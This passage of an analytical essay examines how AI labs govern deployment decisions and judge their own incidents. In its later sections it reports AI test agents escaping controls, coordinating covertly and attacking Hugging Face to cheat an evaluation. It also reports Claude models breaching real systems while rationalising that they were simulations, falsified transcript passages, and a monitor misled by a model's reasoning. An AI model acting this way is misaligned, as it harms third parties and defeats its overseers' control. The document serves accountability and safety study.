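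The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that answer in *Football* (2025). Federations impose arbitration on clubs and athletes, so national courts in the EU must be able to review an award in depth for consistency with EU public policy, which includes competition law and freedom of movement. They must also be able to grant temporary relief and stop the conduct at issue, and they must ignore any national law or sports rule that prevents this.

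The ruling lets a judge whom no federation helped choose review CAS decisions, but only on certain legal questions and only where sport is an economic activity in the EU. It doesn't find CAS biased or let an athlete argue the whole case again. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling could disrupt the established system for reviewing arbitration and that it leaves unclear whether it applies outside sport. The ruling also adds another stage to disputes that are already long. FIFA punished Seraing in 2015, and the club waited ten years to learn that a Belgian court could examine the rules behind the punishment.

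## AI labs' safety committees and deployment reviews: their written powers

RFC Seraing waited ten years, but it had a written ruling to challenge and eventually a court to hear the case. Someone who doubts an AI lab's decision to release a model usually has neither. Executives, directors and advisers make these decisions, and outsiders know their powers mostly from documents that the labs wrote. These documents are good evidence of who is supposed to decide, but not of whether anyone has ever refused to approve a release.

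### The board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing with some users in India without taking the test to the board first. The New York Times published the story in 2024, based on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first disputed the story and later acknowledged that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

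The board's independence and expertise made no difference here, because it couldn't reject a test that nobody had brought to it. A duty to seek approval depends on the lab's ability to notice a launch that went ahead without it. The easiest fix is for the people who run a lab's servers to refuse to give a model any users until they have a signed approval.

### How a decision moves up through OpenAI

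OpenAI's staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on both. The company's leaders can reject that recommendation, and they can also decide without the group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All of these people work for the company, and the first people outside its staff who can object are the members of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

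When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, its four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have helped oversee his own decisions. He was no longer a member by September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a co-founder of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It would learn about safety tests mainly from briefings by the company's leaders.

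### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, counted 20 concessions. Several concern who judges safety decisions:

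- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe all of that board's meetings.
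- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). The agreements still matter because OpenAI would now break a commitment to two states if it removed those powers. The Church of England's safeguarding board and the NCAA's independent panel had no such protection.

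However, outsiders can't read the contract that contains the approval right, and as of September 2026 OpenAI hadn't explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, so they don't know which decisions need approval. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and still gives the final decision to the chief executive unless the board reverses it. The framework therefore differs from the reported terms of the agreements on who makes the final decision. The agreements presumably prevail, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the contract and updating the framework.

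The ban on considering profit is even harder to check, because it concerns what directors think about. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of it, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The incidents don't support that rating, because directors who care only about safety can still make bad decisions. Directors who do consider profit can also find a safety argument for almost any release date.

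### Two requests for delay

In 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He also said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company hadn't resisted when the committee used its authority.

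Kolter's sworn testimony about the two delays is the best public evidence that the committee has any effect, and outsiders have it only because of a lawsuit. It carries some weight because it was given under oath, but it also helped OpenAI by suggesting that the company's oversight works. Kolter's account doesn't include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Outsiders also can't judge whether two delays is a lot without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed.

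When executives don't resist a safety committee, it may be because they respect it or because it asks only for delays they can easily accept. A veto has had a real test when the committee stops a release that the company badly wants.

### Who sits on the committee and who works for it

For most of the year after the restructuring, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two directors OpenAI added in July 2026 joined both boards. Most of the people who oversee the company for the Foundation therefore also run it for its shareholders. Not For Private Gain notes that the two new directors also lead companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

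In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He became the second director without a vote on the company's board, which he joined as an observer. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was a senior adviser at the US government's center for testing AI models. The Foundation said that in his government job he would stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

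In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% over three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge labs by behaviour they can verify from outside. That warning is sensible because the proceedings of the committee he joined are confidential. His appointment gives the committee much more technical knowledge, and his public resignation would embarrass OpenAI. But the board that appointed him still consists mostly of the company's directors.

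The committee's members all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any full-time staff. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but none, as far as outsiders could tell, to oversee the company. Lack of money can't be the reason, since the Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion and it planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year on its charitable work.

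Under the agreements, the company must supply the Foundation with people and resources for free. This saves the charity money, but it is an odd way to staff an overseer. People on loan would probably return to the company, and they would know this when writing a critical memo. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on the briefings it gets. It can demand more reports, but it has to know what to ask for, like the American police boards that must request files from the department.

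Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety and that the nonprofit makes grants. The campaigners took this as a sign that the Foundation doesn't see itself as an overseer. His testimony may not support that reading, since he was asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers.

### Reviews before staff use

Until recently, most of OpenAI's commitments concerned public releases. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, as well as one before release. This is an improvement. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, reports that OpenAI admitted outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad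 internal use.

The new reviews are internal. The Safety and Security Committee may also have to approve staff use, depending on the definition of a safety and security matter, which is unpublished. The power Kolter has publicly described is the power to delay releases, which would not apply to a model that OpenAI never released.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. It described the full version, a structured argument like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has also let four outside groups work on its premises. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found their access much more restricted than the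 "employee level" access Altman had offered.

Under OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026, the company can change the framework without the committee's consent, though the committee can object. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and present important changes to the committee "for oversight". The company publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

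Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. Staff send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the officer and the chief executive, who decide together whether to go ahead. They then share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

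The Trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of the company's directors. Under the policy, Anthropic consults the Trust about changes and sends it the reports, but the Trust cannot veto a release. Its main power is through elections, since trustees who disliked a decision could choose different directors. That might prevent later bad decisions, but it would happen too late to stop the one they objected to.

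Risk managers in banks usually separate the people who take risks from the people who challenge them. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which group Anthropic's officer belongs to. An officer who approves a deployment takes part in the decision, so somebody else should check whether the decision followed the policy.

The difficulty is most obvious in the procedure for reporting violations. Anthropic's staff can anonymously tell the officer that the company may have broken its policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a director instead.

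These are good rules, and few other labs have published any as strong. But the officer approves deployments, so a report of an improper deployment will often be about the officer's own decision. An engineer who thinks the chief executive pushed through an improper deployment would ordinarily report this to the officer, who signed the decision too. It would be simpler to send every such report to a director who took no part in the decision.

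Anthropic has also hired outside reviewers to check its compliance about once a year. They check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause.

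A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. The idea wasn't new at Anthropic, since the 2025 version already let it lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same dangerous capabilities without them.

The new commitment to consider pausing is very hard to break. An investigator can find out whether a company paused, but to show that it failed to consider pausing, she would have to prove that nobody thought about it, and the minutes of one meeting would disprove that. A lab can therefore keep its safety officer, reporting channel and outside checks, and still leave them with few violations to find. Reviewers did credit Anthropic for its safety officer, its outside checks on procedure and its external reviews of risk reports.

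### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other labs have published much less about who decides. Google DeepMind says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, but doesn't identify them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't work out which body at the company could stop a deployment that executives wanted. A recent update extended the framework to internal deployment.

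Meta mentions a leadership team that makes these decisions but gives its board no power over deployment. It has committed to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitment may therefore not apply if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. The institute also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which would discourage the employees most likely to know about a violation from speaking about it.

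Microsoft delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. It also has a chief responsible AI officer, but describes the officer's duties only vaguely. Its ordinary internal audit covers its AI framework. An established audit department has some independence from the managers it checks, and most AI labs have nothing comparable. But Microsoft hasn't made clear whether the auditors assess the risks themselves or only check that managers followed the procedure.

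xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has named no decider, adviser, auditor or overseer. It says that it "may" shut a system down in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing test results, despite a commitment to share them. Since xAI hasn't said who is responsible for such decisions, outsiders can't tell whether somebody overruled the commitment or simply forgot it.

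The table compares the labs on the same features. The Anthropic column follows the May 2025 policy, and the OpenAI column describes the situation after Christiano's appointment.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Kolter, Christiano and directors who also sit on the company's board | One officer and the chief executive, with a separate Trust | Senior executives at Microsoft, a leadership team at Meta, unidentified bodies at Google DeepMind, nobody named at xAI |
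| Appointment and removal | The Foundation's board, mostly made up of company directors | The officer is an executive, while the Trust is separate from management | No known role for outsiders |
| Staff | None known, though the company must supply some | The officer oversees resources for the policy | Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI |
| Access | Briefings, reports on demand, and company board meetings for the chair | Full reports to the officer, then to the board and the Trust | Ordinary internal audit at Microsoft |
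| Power to delay or halt | The committee can halt releases | The officer and the chief executive decide, and the Trust has no veto | Unclear at Google DeepMind, none for Meta's board |
| Internal deployment | Company review before staff use, with the committee's role unclear | The officer approves training as well as deployment | Google DeepMind recently added it |
| Duty to publish | Grounds for major releases, but no known duty to publish the committee's decisions | Summaries of test results | Microsoft publishes models' capabilities and limits, and Google DeepMind makes no commitment to publish test results |

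### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organization SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked all the scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The team weighted the criteria by importance and published a reason for every score.

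The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The table shows governance results for the six labs above, along with their A-to-F grades for governance and accountability from the Future of Life Institute.

| Lab | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Index grade |
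|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | C− |

Of the twelve companies, eight scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well for a board committee. These arrangements are fairly cheap, and large banks have had them for years, so the labs can't argue that the science isn't ready. If a lab copied the best governance rule that any of the twelve had already written for each criterion, it would score 75%.

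A high score doesn't mean that a committee is doing its job. Naver got the same 90% as OpenAI because it wrote that its board or risk committee makes the final decision. The score can't show whether that committee has staff, sees the relevant evidence or has ever disagreed with management. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a lab with good practices but a vague document would score too low. Google DeepMind may well be such a lab.

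The scorers also had a stake in one result, because SaferAI had helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. G42 came second of the twelve on governance. The score may be fair, since G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly outside audits. SaferAI disclosed the connection and published its reasoning, so sceptical readers can check the score.

The Future of Life Institute instead had seven experts grade nine companies, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before Christiano joined OpenAI. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Three of the four measures behind the governance grade concern whistleblowers and only one concerns the company's structure, so the grade mostly reflects how a lab treats employees who speak up. This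 may partly explain why Google DeepMind ranks above Meta and xAI here but below both in the other study.

Some of the labs' critics also have ties to each other. One of the seven experts founded Encode, the advocacy group that employs two of the five people who wrote the Not For Private Gain report. Their agreement about OpenAI's weak points is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected critics would be, though most of those points rest on public texts.

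None of the twelve companies had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. A lab that invites reviewers in without this commitment keeps the power to decide what the public learns from them.

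## How AI labs have judged their own disputed releases and incidents

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of releasing models in violation of their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic then each discovered that models being tested had attacked real organizations. The labs admitted to many problems, including weak security and badly behaved models, but as far as outsiders can tell, none found that it had broken its own safety framework.

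### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. The accusation had possible legal consequences because a new California law, SB 53, had just begun to require large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

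OpenAI denied the charge, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that came with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

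OpenAI decided both what its rule meant and whether the model met the condition. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It used substitute tests, and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. When a safeguard depends on an ability that a lab can't measure well, the lab can nearly always say that nobody has demonstrated it.

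Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, partly so that drafters don't benefit from being vague. OpenAI drafted the framework, found it ambiguous and adopted the reading that allowed the release, though that reading may still be what the drafters intended. OpenAI also supplied some of the evidence against itself, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is the Midas Project's own account. The introduction to OpenAI's safety report said the company was activating the safeguards associated with the High level, but page 29 conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Because OpenAI published that concession, it probably wasn't determined to hide a breach.

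Several people who read the framework rejected OpenAI's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. But nobody had the authority to choose between the two readings before the release, and California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation afterwards, so OpenAI's interpretation stood. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, which would have taken about a paragraph.

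### Disputes at xAI and Google

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

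xAI argued about which models its numerical limit covered, because it is hard to dispute whether a model has crossed such a limit. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. Many of the false pollution readings in Gujarat were also just under the legal limit, so a score this close is worth measuring again, though one score can't show that anybody manipulated it.

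Google's case depended on whether a model was new. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises fresh risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

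If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong, but Google may still have kept its rule. The rule as she quotes it requires evaluations but not the publication of their results, so an outsider can't tell whether a lab ran the tests privately or skipped them. Gallagher writes for the accuser in both cases. Readers can check her dates and scores fairly easily, but not what the companies did internally.

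### What OpenAI decided before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls on their test environment, coordinated on an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and decided.

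| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
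| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | They had blocked the known weaknesses | They restarted the hacking tests |
| 19 July | They detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | They investigated |
| 20 July | They linked it to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier | They told Hugging Face and began containment |
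| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The advice of 27 June was a decision at intake, and nothing in the timeline suggests bad faith. The staff had traced a strange alert to a hacking test, where strange activity is normal, and that probably seemed to explain it. But their advice let the test continue without a wider inquiry. When OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had noticed it in May and the responders had identified it in June.

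This differs from the churches, where bishops knew about the abuse and suppressed it. At OpenAI, the important facts were scattered among people who didn't report them upward, so the safety committee couldn't act on them. The same thing happened with Microsoft's test in India.

Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from later tests and exploited a different flaw. But a proper inquiry in late June might have kept OpenAI from restarting the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. This admission concerns timing and does not settle whether anybody broke a rule by letting the tests continue.

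Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to connect the attack with its own tests. Once a victim has disclosed an attack publicly, the lab can no longer decide alone whether there is an incident to review.

### Whether the models were "Critical"

A lab that judges its own incident may have to decide whether the incident triggers a duty to stop, which under OpenAI's framework begins at the Critical level. Four days after the disclosure, several critics argued that the models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

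Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he also pointed out that the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it isn't clear the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI could also have argued that one or two victims aren't "many" well-defended systems, or that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target. These are respectable arguments, but OpenAI didn't make them to Nolan. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

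Outsiders have to infer OpenAI's later position on the July models. In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, so the company evidently never placed the July models at that level, even though the main one had by then attacked a real company without being told to. Astra's classification makes it harder to claim that OpenAI would never apply its strictest label, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply it to the main July model.

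OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. For that model, the practical result may be close to what a Critical finding would have required. But a voluntary shutdown creates no precedent. If OpenAI had found that the model was Critical, it would have had to specify the safeguards before developing it further, and critics could have held OpenAI to the same reading of the rule for later models.

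The attack also revived the Codex dispute. In February OpenAI had avoided the extra safeguards by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The July models had worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

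The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had first given the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200. To test whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. Any reviewer who depends on the organization for files could use this method to detect missing records without knowing in advance what they are.

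METR still couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, and it couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. It also had far more text than three people could read, so it left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR had no obvious alternative for so much confidential material in so few days, and it reported no sign that the model had protected itself. But it warned that the analysis agents made mistakes and showed poor judgment, and that it had probably missed some of their errors. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified.

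The agreed scope consisted of seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before the agreement as suitable for any such investigation. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a sensible thing to ask, and also one whose answer could move some of the blame from the models to the test. The agreement left out three topics from METR's own list:

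- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour.

The review covered almost none of OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI set the review period to begin on 26 June, which excluded the warnings in May. The advice of 27 June fell within the period, but it wasn't covered because the review's questions were about the agents. OpenAI said it had chosen the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, but confirming this was outside METR's mandate. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check the claims in it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings, but the evidence on whether OpenAI's staff acted properly is still mainly OpenAI's own account.

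The free use of OpenAI's models is unlikely to have won METR's goodwill, since METR announced in August that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. Access to labs may have mattered more, because donors can't supply it. METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It knew that its investigation might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

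The pollution auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure, though they risked losing the next contract rather than the next invitation. METR deserves credit for admitting it, which few reviewers do, but readers still can't correct for the effect because they can't tell which sentences METR softened. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the review, and METR also changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The published findings were embarrassing enough for OpenAI that the pressure probably affected the wording more than the substance.

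### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. It began looking on 23 July, suspended the tests the same day and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The organizations hadn't noticed, so Anthropic could probably have kept the break-ins secret, at least for a while, but it published an account on 30 July.

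In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In their written reasoning, the models mostly described the real systems they found as part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation.

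By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September, it published a full assessment that treated the incidents as serious cases of misalignment.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | Three, in six test runs | Four, in seven test runs |
| Material searched | About 141,000 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
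| Main diagnosis | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, after a misconfiguration had let them out |
| Why Claude Mythos 5 continued | It believed that it was in a simulation | It explained away strong evidence that it wasn't |
| The research model that stopped by itself | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck, because it carried on in most reruns |

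Anthropic reached the new diagnosis by experimenting on the transcripts. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

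Anthropic also reran the model from the point just before it committed to its most harmful plan, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at around 45%. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, correcting it should have changed the behaviour, and mostly it didn't. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from carrying out the original plan. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, and it warned that edited reruns can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly.

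Anthropic's first assessment relied too much on Claude's own account. The company wrote in September that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Michigan State made a similar mistake when it let Nassar's explanation frame the case and asked his colleagues whether it was plausible. An automated monitor that Anthropic later tried on the Mythos 5 transcript failed in the same way, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

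The July diagnosis was also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, since a misconfigured test in another company's environment is easy to fix, while a misaligned model raises doubts about a product. Anthropic had also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic. Outside readers had good reason to suspect that it had admitted to the smaller failing. But even in July, Anthropic criticized Mythos 5's conduct and warned that its account reflected only its current understanding. Anthropic's explanation is that it wanted to disclose quickly. A week isn't long for such an investigation, and Anthropic would have done better to publish the facts in July and leave the diagnosis for later.

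It is unclear why the verdict changed. Anthropic had more time and better methods. It also knew that METR would probably examine the same transcripts, since the two were already discussing a review in July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was harder to excuse those actions by saying the model wrongly believed its environment was sealed. Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour in that testing to be severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

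The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had delegated its July search to AI agents, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, searched them and discovered the incident. The need to give an outsider a complete file exposed the case before METR's investigation had begun. Terrill and Ingram suggested that police investigators are more careful when a civilian body will read their files, and this incident is a rare observable example of the same effect.

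Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models and only Anthropic has the transcripts.

Like METR's report on OpenAI, Anthropic's accounts deal mainly with the models and the test environments. Anthropic conceded that it had relied on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only samples of test transcripts, after the fact. A finding that a model was reckless doesn't establish whether these management failures also broke a commitment in the company's safety policy.

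### The terms of METR's second investigation

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Its terms, as Anthropic described them, are better than those at OpenAI.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, longer if both agree |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
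| Subject | Seven agreed questions about the agents, with OpenAI's own investigation and remedies excluded | Four incidents |
| Access to staff | Nine researchers, interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not covered in Anthropic's summary of the terms |
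| Result | Published on 26 August | None listed on METR's home page on 5 December |

The longer period matters most, because METR saw only a few weeks of the behaviour at OpenAI and couldn't say whether it belonged to a broader pattern. With transcripts from before and after the incidents, METR can look for one. Staff who may speak freely can also tell investigators which files to ask for. Reviewers of police departments and churches have often lacked that help.

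Eight weeks from 9 September would have ended in early November. In early December, METR's home page had no report on the Anthropic incidents, nor did its list of updates from late November. That list is incomplete, since it also omits METR's report on OpenAI. Anthropic and METR may have extended the investigation, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. Until METR publishes, the only full account of the incidents is from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

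### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's judgments about risk several times and hasn't always agreed with them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) judged in May that the report's reasoning didn't adequately support its conclusion, but did not find that the models were dangerous.

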